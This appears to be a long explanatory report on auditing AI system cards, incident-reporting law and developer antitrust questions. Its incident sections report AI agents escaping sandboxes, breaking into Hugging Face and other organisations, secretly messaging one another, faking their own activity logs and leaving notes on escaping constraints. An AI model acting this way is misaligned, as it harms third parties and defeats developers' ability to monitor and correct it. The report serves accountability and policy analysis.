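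Arena, which runs the leaderboard, disputed some of the paper's facts. For example, it put the share of open models on the leaderboard at 40.9%, compared with 8.8% in the paper. That correction affects the claim about which companies benefit, but not the effect of choosing the best of 27 scores.

Suppose all 27 variants are equally good, and their measured scores vary by chance around the true value, following a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 points. The probability that one score is less than z standard deviations above the true value is Φ(z), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. The probability that all 27 scores fall below that level is Φ(z)^27. The highest score therefore averages almost exactly two standard deviations above the true value, so the company would gain about 20 points on average without improving anything.

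| Number of equally good runs | Average of the best run, in standard deviations above the true value | Chance that at least one run is two or more above |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2% |
| 5 | 1.2 | 11% |
| 10 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 27 | 2.0 | 46% |
| 100 | 2.5 | 90% |

The first few repetitions help most, and five runs give more than half the advantage of 27. The table's figures are for independent runs, and the gain is smaller if the runs tend to go wrong together.

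Selecting which run to report is most dangerous when a test has a pass mark. For example, a framework might bar release if a model lies in more than 50% of its answers on a test. If the model's true rate is 52% and results vary between runs with a standard deviation of two points, a single run has a 16% chance of coming in under the limit. The chance that at least one run does so is 58% with five runs and 82% with ten. The number of runs therefore matters for a narrow pass like Grok 4.1 Thinking's on the MASK test.

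In tests of dangerous abilities, the cautious approach is to report the highest score, since an attacker needs to succeed only once. A developer that tried ten ways of getting a model to design a pathogen and published only the average or the weakest result would understate the danger, even if every number in the model card were correct.

An outsider can rerun the test 20 or 30 times and see where the published score falls. If the reruns average 70 with a standard deviation of 1.5, a published 73 looks suspicious because the best of 27 runs would typically score that high. But a single run would score 73 or higher about once in 44 attempts, and the developer may have used different settings. The outsider can't tell from the published score how many runs the developer made.

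Different settings are a common explanation for a retest score lower than the one the developer reported. Reiter (2025), a computer scientist who blogs about evaluation, described how Alejandro Cuadron reran SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, on OpenAI's o1 model and got a much lower score than OpenAI had reported. According to Reiter, OpenAI had altered the benchmark in a way that raised the score and "could perhaps be justified", but he still considered it gaming because the result was no longer comparable with other companies' scores. An investigator should therefore copy the developer's set-up as closely as the card allows before treating a lower score as evidence of selection.

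### Whether the test questions were in the training data

A model trained on a test's questions and answers can score well by reproducing memorized answers. Researchers call the presence of test material in training data contamination. It often happens by accident, because people copy public tests onto websites that developers later use as training data.

Oren and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, devised a test, with a known false-positive rate, for whether a model was trained on a benchmark's questions. The questions in a benchmark file usually appear in an arbitrary order, but a model that memorised the file may assign that order a higher probability than a shuffled one. There is no reason to expect this from a model that never saw the file.

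To run the test, the investigator computes the probability the model assigns to the whole file in its published order and in, for example, 99 random shuffles. If the model never saw the file, the published order is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking of 100, so it comes first only 1% of the time. If b of m shuffles are at least as probable as the published order, the p-value is (b + 1)/(m + 1). An investigator who flags a model only when the p-value is 0.01 or less will wrongly flag at most 1% of clean models.

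The test's false positive rate is guaranteed only if the benchmark's questions are in an arbitrary order. If they are sorted by topic or difficulty, a model may assign that order a higher probability simply because it makes more sense. False positives also become more likely as more benchmarks are tested. An investigator who tests 100 of them at the 1% level should expect about one false positive even if the model is uncontaminated. Dividing the threshold by the number of benchmarks corrects for this but makes real contamination harder to detect.

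Oren and colleagues could detect contamination with as few as 1,000 questions when the file had appeared only a few times in the training data. They also audited five publicly accessible models and found little evidence of widespread contamination. A negative result is weak evidence that a model wasn't contaminated, because a developer could shuffle or paraphrase the questions before training. That would remove the model's preference for the published order, but the model could still remember the answers.

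Outsiders also can't easily run this test on closed models, because it requires the probability the model assigns to text the investigator supplies. When Cai and colleagues surveyed providers in March 2025, OpenAI revealed probabilities only for the 20 most likely tokens at each step of an answer, and Anthropic revealed none.

A simpler check, which works on any model, is to write new questions in the style of the benchmark and compare the model's scores on the old and new sets. If a model gets 90% on 200 old questions and 75% on 200 new ones, the gap is about four times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference), so chance is unlikely to explain it. The new questions may be harder, but giving both sets to people, or to a model that predates the benchmark, helps to rule that out.

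Contamination can bias a safety test in either direction. A model that has memorised which requests it should refuse looks safer than it is, while one that has memorised the answers to a biology exam meant to reveal dangerous knowledge looks more dangerous than it is. Outsiders can't check for contamination when the test questions are secret.

### Repeating a reported safety test

Suppose a system card reports that a model almost never deletes a user's files without permission. An investigator checking this claim has to decide how many times to run the test. With too few runs, even a model that fails regularly will probably pass every time.

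If the model fails with probability p on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − p)^n. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one, the investigator needs that number to be 0.05 or less:

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

For small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p, and ln(0.05) is about −3, so n is about 3/p. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that happens once in 1,000 runs, an investigator needs about 3,000 runs (2,995 by the exact formula). With 300 runs, the chance is 26%. In a product that handles a million of these tasks a day, the same failure would happen about 1,000 times a day.

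The same calculation can also estimate how high the failure rate could be when testing finds no failures. If an investigator or the developer sees none in 3,000 runs, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000, at 95% confidence. If a system card reports none in 100 runs, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. Readers can apply this to any system card that gives the number of runs, and they should be suspicious of words like "never" when a card leaves that number out.

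When failures do occur, the investigator can compare them with the developer's figure. Suppose the card gives a failure rate of 0.1%, and an outsider sees five failures in 1,000 runs. At the developer's rate, we would expect one failure, and five or more would occur only about 0.4% of the time, so either the figure is wrong or the two tests differed.

Runs may also be less independent than they look. A tester who sends one prompt 3,000 times learns how the model handles that prompt, but little about how it handles the variety of things customers ask. It's usually better to write several hundred different prompts, repeat each a few times and treat each prompt's repetitions as a group.

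Investigators often use a second model to grade thousands of outputs, but when real failures are rare, the grader's mistakes can outnumber them. Suppose 3,000 outputs include three real failures. If the grader wrongly marks 1% of the good outputs as failures, it will add about 30 false ones. A person therefore has to read every output the grader marks as a failure, and a sample of those it passes.

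Outsiders often can't reproduce a developer's test conditions, because developers often test versions without safeguards that outsiders can't buy. If the version on sale refuses to answer, outsiders can't tell whether the model's underlying ability matches what the model card reports. They can still test the safeguards. If the card calls a filter effective but it fails on ordinary requests, that is among the strongest findings an investigator can make without the developer's help.

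### What an anomaly supports

Even a good test produces many false alarms if concealment is rare. Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of every 1,000 system cards conceal a shortcut, and that a test flags 70% of those and 7% of the rest. It would flag 35 cards that conceal a shortcut and about 66 that don't, so only about a third of its flags would be correct.

That is a good enough reason to ask for records, which could settle the matter. It would be a poor basis for announcing that a developer lied. Each kind of anomaly calls for different records:

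| Anomaly | Innocent explanation | Records to request |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers differ from the reference | A new filter, changed instructions or different serving software | Identifiers of the tested and released versions, and the log of changes between them |
| The published score is well above outsiders' reruns | Different settings or tools | Every run of the test, including discarded ones, with dates |
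| The model prefers the published order of the questions | Copies of the test on public websites | Results of the developer's own searches of its training data |
| Failures are more common than the card states | Different prompts, grading or safeguards | The original prompts, outputs and grading decisions |

An investigator can strengthen the evidence for an anomaly before asking the developer about it. Repeating the test on another day, from another account and with a second team makes a temporary fault a less likely explanation. So does running the test on a rival's model, as the engineers did with the BMW. To learn what anyone at the company knew, outsiders still have to ask the developer or turn to a regulator with the power to demand records and access to the model.

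Volkswagen's case followed this course. After the engineers published their figures, the company told regulators that technical problems and unexpected driving conditions had caused the high emissions. In December 2014 it announced a recall to update the software. California's regulator tested the updated cars in May 2015 and found that they still emitted far too much on the road. The regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency then made clear that they would not approve Volkswagen's 2016 diesel models until the company explained the high emissions. On 3 September 2015, almost 16 months after the engineers' report, Volkswagen admitted that it had installed software to defeat the test. The agency's first formal notice, two weeks later, covered about 482,000 cars, some from as far back as the 2009 model year.

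## Hidden incidents: reporting deadlines and how the 2026 cases surfaced

Outsiders can test a model once it is on sale, but they can't observe what an unreleased model does inside the company. If an agent escapes a test environment and gets into someone else's servers, outsiders will hear of it only if the victim notices, an insider talks or the developer reports it. California, New York and the EU require developers to report some incidents. But the deadlines mostly depend on when the developer learns of an incident, and California's definition excludes most of the incidents that became public in 2026.

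### When each deadline starts

| Rule | Event | What starts the clock | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, ordinary rule | Critical safety incident | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days | California's Office of Emergency Services |
| SB 53, urgent rule | Critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | The developer discovers that risk | 24 hours | Whichever authority suits the emergency, such as the police |
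| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | The developer learns of the incident | 72 hours | New York's Department of Financial Services |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Not specified | "Without undue delay" | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| EU code of practice | Serious incident | The developer becomes aware that its model was involved | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

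Under the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the 15-day reporting period runs from "discovering the critical safety incident", not from the incident. The synopsis in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) mistakenly gives the deadline as 15 days from the incident, although the detailed summary later in the document is correct.

SB 53's 24-hour reporting rule applies only to events that meet the definition of a critical safety incident, so a developer that discovers a dangerous event outside that definition has no duty under the law to report it within 24 hours.

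A report to the Office of Emergency Services must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use of the model. The statute doesn't require the date of discovery, so the office can't tell from these four items whether a report arrived on time. The office could fix this by asking for the discovery date on its form.

New York's shorter deadline also depends on what the developer knows, but the wording has changed. Under the bill the legislature passed in June 2025, the 72 hours started when the developer learned of an incident, or learned enough to reasonably believe that one had occurred. When Governor Kathy Hochul announced a deal on amendments that December, her office described the deadline as running from "determining" that an incident had occurred. A developer can suspect an incident for weeks before determining that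 one occurred, so a lawyer should work from the amended statute rather than summaries of the earlier bill.

The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider than the American ones. It covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental-rights law, and serious harm to property or the environment, with no minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. The safety chapter of the EU's voluntary code of practice (2025) gives signatories two days to file a first report on disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. Signatories also agree to consider looking for incidents in outside sources, such as police and media reports, which makes it somewhat harder for a developer to avoid reporting an incident by not looking for it.

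### Whether an intrusion without injuries counts in California

SB 53 defines a critical safety incident in four ways. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a good test of whether each definition covers an AI agent breaking into another company's servers when nobody is hurt.

**Access to model weights.** An incident meets this test only if someone accesses, alters or steals a frontier model's weights without authorisation and death or bodily injury results. An intrusion that injures nobody does not qualify, even if the intruder steals the weights.

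**Catastrophic harm.** The harm must result from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk". The definition of catastrophic risk includes a cyberattack by a model acting without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. It also requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The Hugging Face attack appears to fit both descriptions, but fell far below that threshold. Property can be intangible, so a very costly intrusion could qualify without injuring anyone. A fall in a company's share value doesn't count, according to the Assembly committee's analysis.

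The more natural reading is that the harm itself must be catastrophic, though a lawyer might argue that any harm is enough once a risk of that size has begun to materialise.

**Loss of control.** OpenAI lost control of its agents, but this category also requires death or bodily injury.

**Deception of the developer** covers a model using deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this, and in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. This category doesn't require actual harm.

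The argument for reporting the attack depends on this last category. According to the news site Mission Local, a report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs. Faking a log that the developer uses for monitoring is fairly clearly deception.

The exclusion for evaluations is harder to apply. The statute excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deception, and OpenAI's was designed to measure hacking ability. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes the exclusion more broadly, saying the act expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED also says the models had instructions to hack but not to leave the test environment. OpenAI could reply that an evaluation that rewards models for getting around defences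 also invites them to get around OpenAI's own.

An earlier Anthropic test falls more clearly within the exclusion. In April a researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message, and it did. KQED reports that Mythos then also found a way to the wider internet. The researcher had invited the breakout and the message but arguably not the internet access, so an investigator would need the researcher's exact instructions.

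The final element, materially increased catastrophic risk, is the weakest part of the case for reporting. Agents that can break into a technology company without human direction might also break into a hospital or a power company. But these agents were looking for the answers to a test, and Hugging Face stopped them without any known harm close to the statutory scale. The act doesn't specify a baseline for measuring the increase in risk.

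Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at California's Office of Emergency Services, testified at an Assembly hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reported. METR published its findings about the logs later that month, so Snow's testimony doesn't show how the office would treat them. A spokesperson later told Mission Local only that the act wasn't meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable.

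The office's conclusion is defensible, but the deception category is more open to interpretation than the office acknowledged. A developer in doubt can report anyway, since the act has no penalty for reporting too much. Victims can also report, because the Cal OES page on the *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* links to a portal that accepts confidential reports from both the public and developers. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's.

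### How poor monitoring postpones the deadline

The 15-day reporting period starts when a developer discovers an incident. A developer that doesn't monitor its models closely discovers incidents late, so it may lawfully report them late, and it has no deadline for incidents it never discovers.

Suppose a developer reviews its agents' logs every T days, and each review has a probability p of catching a particular incident. If incidents happen at random times, the first review comes T/2 days afterwards on average. It takes 1/p reviews on average to catch the incident, so the developer waits another T days 1/p − 1 times. The average time to discovery is therefore:

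T/2 + T(1/p − 1) = T(1/p − 1/2)

A developer that reviews its logs weekly and catches 90% of incidents in each review will discover an incident after about four days on average. One that reviews its logs every 30 days and catches half will take an average of 45 days. If both report on the last day SB 53 permits, the first will report 19 days after the incident and the second 60 days after. Cutting the deadline to 48 hours would reduce the second developer's delay only to 47 days, still far longer than the first developer's delay under the present rule.

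California is considering cutting its 15-day reporting deadline to 48 hours. A panel of experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom recommended the change in November, along with expanded incident reporting, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. Widening the range of reportable incidents would probably achieve more than shortening the deadline. The panel also proposed requiring independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). This would probably also achieve more than a shorter deadline, because outside testers might notice what the developer's own staff had missed.

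According to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*, OpenAI suggested in August that SB 53 should explicitly require developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, including for behaviour that could get around other companies' security. A developer with that duty could be at fault for failing to monitor its models, regardless of what it found.

SB 53 already allows a weaker version of this argument. A large developer has to follow its own safety framework, which must cover how it identifies critical safety incidents and manages the risk that a model used internally will circumvent oversight. If the developer promises continuous monitoring there and then switches it off, it breaks the law that day, even if it never learns of an incident. An investigator who can't prove when a developer discovered an incident should therefore check what the developer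 promised in its framework about looking for incidents.

### When a company counts as knowing

SB 53 doesn't define "discovering". Federal rules on health data breaches show how a legislature or agency can close this gap. Under those rules, an organisation discovers a breach on the first day it knows of it, or would have known with reasonable diligence. The organisation is treated as knowing what any employee knows, except the person who committed the breach. SB 53 has no such rule, so a developer can argue that it only has to report what it actually knew about.

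Even so, a company can't claim ignorance just because its executives hadn't heard. Section 2332 of California's Civil Code treats a company as having notice of whatever its agent has notice of and ought, with ordinary care, to pass on. Suppose an engineer whose job is to monitor AI agents reads an alert on 1 June and recognises a reportable incident, but the chief executive hears of it only on 22 June. The 15 days should run from 1 June, so the report would be due on 16 June. If the only person who knew was a designer who had seen a colleague's joke about it, the company would have a better argument that it hadn't yet discovered the incident.

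Knowledge of an incident can also be split among employees. One engineer might know that an agent reached the internet on Saturday night, while another has read that hackers broke into a company that same night. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court allowed a jury to combine what different employees knew. Other courts have been reluctant to do this where the law requires an intent to deceive. Nobody has tested the approach on SB 53, or asked a court whether a company "discovers" an incident when an automated monitor flags it but no person reads the alert.

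In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case, the US Supreme Court treated a company as knowing a fact if it believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. The Court called this wilful blindness, and it requires more than recklessness or negligence. A developer that never paid for decent monitoring would probably be negligent, but a manager who reads that agents have probably escaped and tells the team to stop checking would meet both conditions for wilful blindness. California courts might not apply the same test to SB 53, but it's a sensible guide to the evidence an investigator would want.

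In a letter of 3 August to Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general drew on press reports to list possible warning signs from before the attack. They alleged that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, on escaping OpenAI's constraints. They also alleged that monitoring systems had been disconnected in some earlier tests of the models, and that employees sometimes struggled to keep up with the data from simultaneous evaluations.

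These allegations would prove different things. If staff were overwhelmed, that would suggest negligence. Disconnecting the monitoring or leaving it off would be wilful blindness only if someone did so to avoid finding out; doing so by mistake would be careless. The notes matter most, because anyone who had read and understood them would have had good reason to expect an escape. The attorneys general asked OpenAI to preserve all material about its "discovery or awareness" of the attack and about any earlier intrusions. Those records could show who read the notes and when. OpenAI maintains that it learned of the loss of control only from Hugging Face.

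### How the 2026 incidents came to light

The Hugging Face attack has the most complete timeline. OpenAI's agents attacked the company from 11 to 13 July, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which OpenAI published in August. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself, reported it to the FBI and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI worked out on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and said so publicly the next day.

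Mission Local reports that Anthropic and Meta later announced incidents in which their models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Anthropic's announcement on 30 July concerned three organisations, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (July 2026). In September, Reuters tied OpenAI to the hijacking of a German website in May. The company had not disclosed the incident.

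In the table below, "unknown" means that none of the accounts named in this section establishes the date or the person.

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer knew | When the victim, an authority or the public was told | Who noticed first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July, 9 days after the attack began; OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May | Victim already knew; OpenAI told the public on 21 July, 1 day after it knew | Hugging Face |
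| OpenAI model escapes a test environment and posts to GitHub, a site for sharing code | Unknown | Unknown | Public, 20 July | Unknown; OpenAI announced it |
| OpenAI agents hijack a German website | May | Unknown | Public, September, at least 96 days later | Unknown; Reuters made it public |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations | From April | Unknown | Public, 30 July, 91 to 120 days after the earliest tests involved | Unknown; Anthropic announced it |
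| Meta model gains access to outside systems | Unknown | Unknown | Public, between late July and mid-September | Unknown; Meta announced it |

Only the first row has enough dates to separate slow discovery from slow disclosure. OpenAI took nine days to recognise the attack as its own and one day to announce it. If SB 53 had covered the attack, a report would have been due by 4 August, or by 22 July under a 48-hour rule. OpenAI's public announcement came before both dates, so a shorter deadline would have made no difference. Better monitoring might have eliminated most of the nine-day delay.

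An investigator could argue that OpenAI should have known on 16 July, when Hugging Face published its announcement. OpenAI was running hacking tests at the time and could have checked its logs that day. That would move the 15-day deadline to 31 July, which OpenAI's announcement would still have met. The irregular activity in May can't start the 15-day period for an attack that hadn't yet happened, although that activity may have been a separate incident.

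The gap of three months or more for Anthropic's breaches and the German website could be due to late discovery or delayed disclosure. Anthropic may have discovered its breaches in late July and announced them within days, or it may have known about them for weeks. Its internal tickets would show when it discovered them.

Hugging Face, the victim in the best-documented case, discovered the attack itself, and journalists exposed the case that OpenAI had not announced. The developers disclosed the rest. None of these accounts credits a regulator with finding an incident. Anthropic's announcement came nine days after OpenAI's, and Meta's followed in the same period. Publicity about the Hugging Face attack may have led other companies to search old logs or to publish what they already knew. If Hugging Face's security had been weaker, several incidents might have stayed hidden.

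Nobody can estimate from these five cases how often such incidents happen or what share of them surface, because the sample includes only incidents that surfaced. KQED noted in July that Google DeepMind, Meta, Mistral and xAI had disclosed no similar incidents, but that this didn't mean they had had none. Meta later announced that it had had one.

Known delays will also look shorter than delays in general, because the slowest cases haven't surfaced yet. An incident on 1 October 2026 that took as long to emerge as the German one would become public on 5 January 2027 at the earliest.

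A regulator with two separate lists of incidents could estimate the total, including undiscovered incidents, with a method that biologists use to count animals. Suppose victims report 10 intrusions by a developer's agents, a review of the developer's logs finds 20, and five appear on both lists. The review found half of the intrusions that victims reported. If it also found half of all the others, the total is about 10 × 20 / 5 = 40. The two lists together contain 25 different intrusions, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

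The estimate assumes that being on one list doesn't make an intrusion more likely to be on the other. But noisy attacks are easier for everyone to find, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. A developer that searches its logs only after a victim complains would lower it further. The regulator would therefore need a review that began without the victims' list, and it would also need far more cases than 2026 has produced.

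### Telling late discovery from concealment

A long delay can mean that the developer knew nothing about the incident, suspected something but didn't follow it up, or knew and deliberately concealed it.

The time between discovering an incident and reporting it reveals more about possible concealment than the total delay does. A developer that takes 100 days to discover an incident and reports it the next day has a monitoring problem. If it knew by the second day but didn't report the incident until the hundredth, it needs to explain the delay, although it may have spent part of that time establishing the facts or helping the police.

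Investigators should identify the first alert, the first person who read it and the first message that passed it upwards, then examine what people did next. If staff left an alert unread for six weeks but raised the alarm within an hour of opening it, they probably discovered the incident late rather than concealed it. Signs of concealment include an instruction to keep the matter out of writing, downgrading the incident without any new facts, and a public assurance approved by someone who had already read the alert. Deleted logs are ambiguous because many systems delete old logs automatically, so investigators should check whether the deletion followed the usual schedule.

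On the public evidence, OpenAI did not conceal the Hugging Face attack once it knew about it. The one-day interval is hard to reconcile with a cover-up, although Hugging Face's own announcement had already made secrecy difficult. It is less clear what OpenAI knew before July. METR and Redwood Research, another AI research group, investigated the agents' behaviour with OpenAI's permission, but only for the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, they agreed not to examine how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well the company had investigated the problem. Their report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did but provides very little evidence of who at OpenAI knew. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that OpenAI appeared to have continued "business as usual" despite red flags. OpenAI didn't respond to the site's request for comment.

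The German website incident is the case most likely to involve concealment, because OpenAI hadn't disclosed it when Reuters reported it. But OpenAI may not have detected it. If the company did know in May, SB 53 probably didn't require it to report the hijacking, since nobody was injured. Not disclosing it could still matter under consumer law if OpenAI was reassuring the public about its controls at the time. California's lawsuit and a federal inquiry may bring out the company's internal records, but this would need to happen before any limitation period runs out.

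### What California will disclose in 2027

Even a prompt and complete report to California may never reach the public. SB 53 exempts critical safety incident reports, developers' assessments of risk from internal use, and reports from employees covered by its whistleblower rules from the state's public-records law. The section, reproduced in full on the legal research site Counsel Stack, allows the Attorney General or the Office of Emergency Services to share incident and employee reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. Lawmakers may therefore receive redacted versions, as CalMatters (2025) reported shortly before the act took effect.

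There are good reasons for some of this secrecy. A detailed account of an intrusion could help someone repeat it, and developers may report more candidly if competitors can't read the results. But secrecy also keeps the reports from the people most likely to spot a false one, such as victims and outside researchers. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al.) describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence about AI risks for later policy, and states that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

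From 1 January 2027 the office must produce an annual summary for the Legislature and the Governor, with "anonymized and aggregated information" about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed since the previous summary. The first should therefore cover reports since the act took effect. SB 53 does not exempt these summaries from public-records requests.

Readers will probably learn roughly how many incidents the office reviewed, and perhaps how many fell into each category or involved internal use, but probably not which developers were responsible, whom the incidents harmed or how long the developers took to discover them. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, so the office may have to leave out even the type of incident to keep a developer anonymous.

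The summary will probably omit the Hugging Face attack, which the office has said fell below the threshold. From what is publicly known, the other incidents in the table would be hard to fit within the definition. A total of zero could mean that no critical safety incident occurred, but it could also mean that developers failed to discover incidents, read the definition narrowly or broke the law. At the August hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

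Lawmakers could make the number more useful by asking the office how many reports it received and rejected, how many came from the public, and how it decides whether an incident qualifies. Journalists could request the same figures and any written criteria. SB 53's exemption doesn't mention the figures or the criteria, though the office might rely on other exemptions in the public-records law.

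## Recognising covert coordination between developers

Two AI developers can agree to skip a safety test without anyone else knowing, and each company's decision then looks like an ordinary business choice. An investigator usually starts with two companies that did the same thing at about the same time, and has to find out whether they agreed to.

### What counts as an agreement

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act covers any "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy" in restraint of trade. In *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), the Supreme Court looked for "a conscious commitment to a common scheme", which companies can make with a nod or a phone call, without signing anything. In criminal cartel cases the agreement is itself the offence, so prosecutors don't have to prove that anyone carried it out. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, quotes a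 Justice Department manual on this point.

Copying a competitor isn't an agreement. Suppose one developer publishes a system card that doesn't report a month-long bioweapons test. A rival reads the card, works out that running the test would cost it four weeks of sales, and drops the test too. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism. It may be bad for safety, but it doesn't violate section 1 of the Sherman Act, because each company decided alone.

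The leading case is *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007). Telephone and internet subscribers alleged that the big regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories and to obstruct smaller rivals. They inferred this agreement mainly from the companies' similar behaviour. The Supreme Court dismissed the suit because each company had its own reasons to behave that way. It held that a plaintiff must allege enough facts "to suggest that an agreement was made". This is a serious obstacle for private parties, who need those facts before a court will let them demand the other side's documents. A regulator that can demand documents before suing is in a much better position.

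EU law reaches further than US law because Article 101 covers both agreements and "concerted practices", in which companies knowingly replace the risks of competition with practical cooperation. UK law uses the same two concepts. In *T-Mobile Netherlands* (2009), the EU's Court of Justice held that a single meeting between competitors can be enough. The Court also presumes that a company that learns a competitor's plans and stays in the market takes them into account. If one head of safety merely told another on a call that her company would skip a test, that call could be unlawful in the EU, while a US court would probably want evidence that both had committed themselves. According to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026), the European Commission's acting head of competition said in March 2026 that the Commission could pursue collusion through pricing algorithms without proving a formal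 agreement.

Parallel conduct alone is weak evidence in Europe too. In *Woodpulp* (1993), the Court of Justice held that such conduct proves a concerted practice only if coordination is the only plausible explanation.

### Evidence that goes beyond parallel conduct

Investigators rarely find a written agreement, so courts allow them to prove an agreement with circumstantial evidence. American lawyers use the term "plus factors" for facts, beyond the parallel conduct itself, that suggest an agreement. The table applies the most common plus factors to two developers that have dropped the same test.

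| Additional fact | Why it suggests an agreement | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the test alone would have lost the company customers | Managers would seldom take that risk without an assurance from the rival | They thought customers didn't care |
| The people who made the decision spoke to each other just before it | They had the opportunity to agree | They meet regularly for legitimate joint research |
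| Both companies abruptly abandoned a long-standing practice | Independent decisions seldom coincide so closely | A new study had discredited the test |
| Both gave the same false reason, in similar words | They may have prepared the explanation together | One copied the other's published statement |
| They exchanged unpublished test plans | Each knew what the other would do | They needed the plans for a joint evaluation |

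The most important question is usually whether a developer would gain from dropping a test even if its rivals kept theirs. If dropping the test saves it money whatever its rivals do, an agreement isn't needed to explain the decision. Investigators should therefore look for the company's own forecast of what would happen if it dropped the test and its rival didn't.

An invitation and matching responses can be enough evidence of coordination. In *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), a manager at a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, demanding that they impose minimum ticket prices on other cinemas. He named all eight on every letter, so each distributor knew that its rivals had received the same demand. They largely complied, although none could have gained much by complying alone. The Supreme Court inferred an agreement without any evidence that the distributors had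 spoken to one another.

Even suspicious internal messages may not be enough to prove coordination. When four US mobile carriers raised the price of text messages, customers sued, and in 2010 a federal appeals court allowed the case to proceed. The customers found an email in which a T-Mobile employee called an increase "colusive" [sic], but the same court ruled for the carriers in 2015. The employee hadn't taken part in any agreement, and four companies that watch one another closely can raise prices together without agreeing to.

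### Open safety cooperation

Developers can lawfully work together in many ways. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists joint testing, sharing incident and near-miss reports, pooling computing power and writing technical standards. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety evaluations on the other's public models and published the results. US courts would normally judge such projects under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

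In 2014 the US Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said that companies could share technical information about cyber threats if they kept it separate from prices, output and business plans. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* suggests that the same approach could cover AI developers sharing information about model vulnerabilities, malicious uses and defensive techniques. Discussing release dates, training investment or the pace of development would be riskier, because developers compete on these.

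Lawful cooperation can also conceal an unlawful agreement, because it brings together the people who would have to make one. A meeting to compare methods for detecting deceptive models is harmless, but it stops being so if the participants stay on to discuss which tests each company will leave out of its next system card. An investigator should ask for agendas, minutes and attendance lists, and compare them with when each company changed its testing plans.

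### A publicly proposed slowdown

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging developers to slow their work on the most capable models until safety research could catch up. About an hour later, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, shared it with the comment "Dario is right", according to The Legal 500's *Demandados por querer ir más despacio (Video)* (2026). Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

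Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in federal court in California. In *Buist v. Anthropic*, they allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. The complaint cites no internal documents or confidential witnesses, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026). The plaintiffs argue that the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public.

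The plaintiffs also cite a sequence of statements by AI executives as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating and went ahead anyway. Amodei had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow antitrust waiver. Two days later Altman said OpenAI didn't intend to wait for one, and the next day its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

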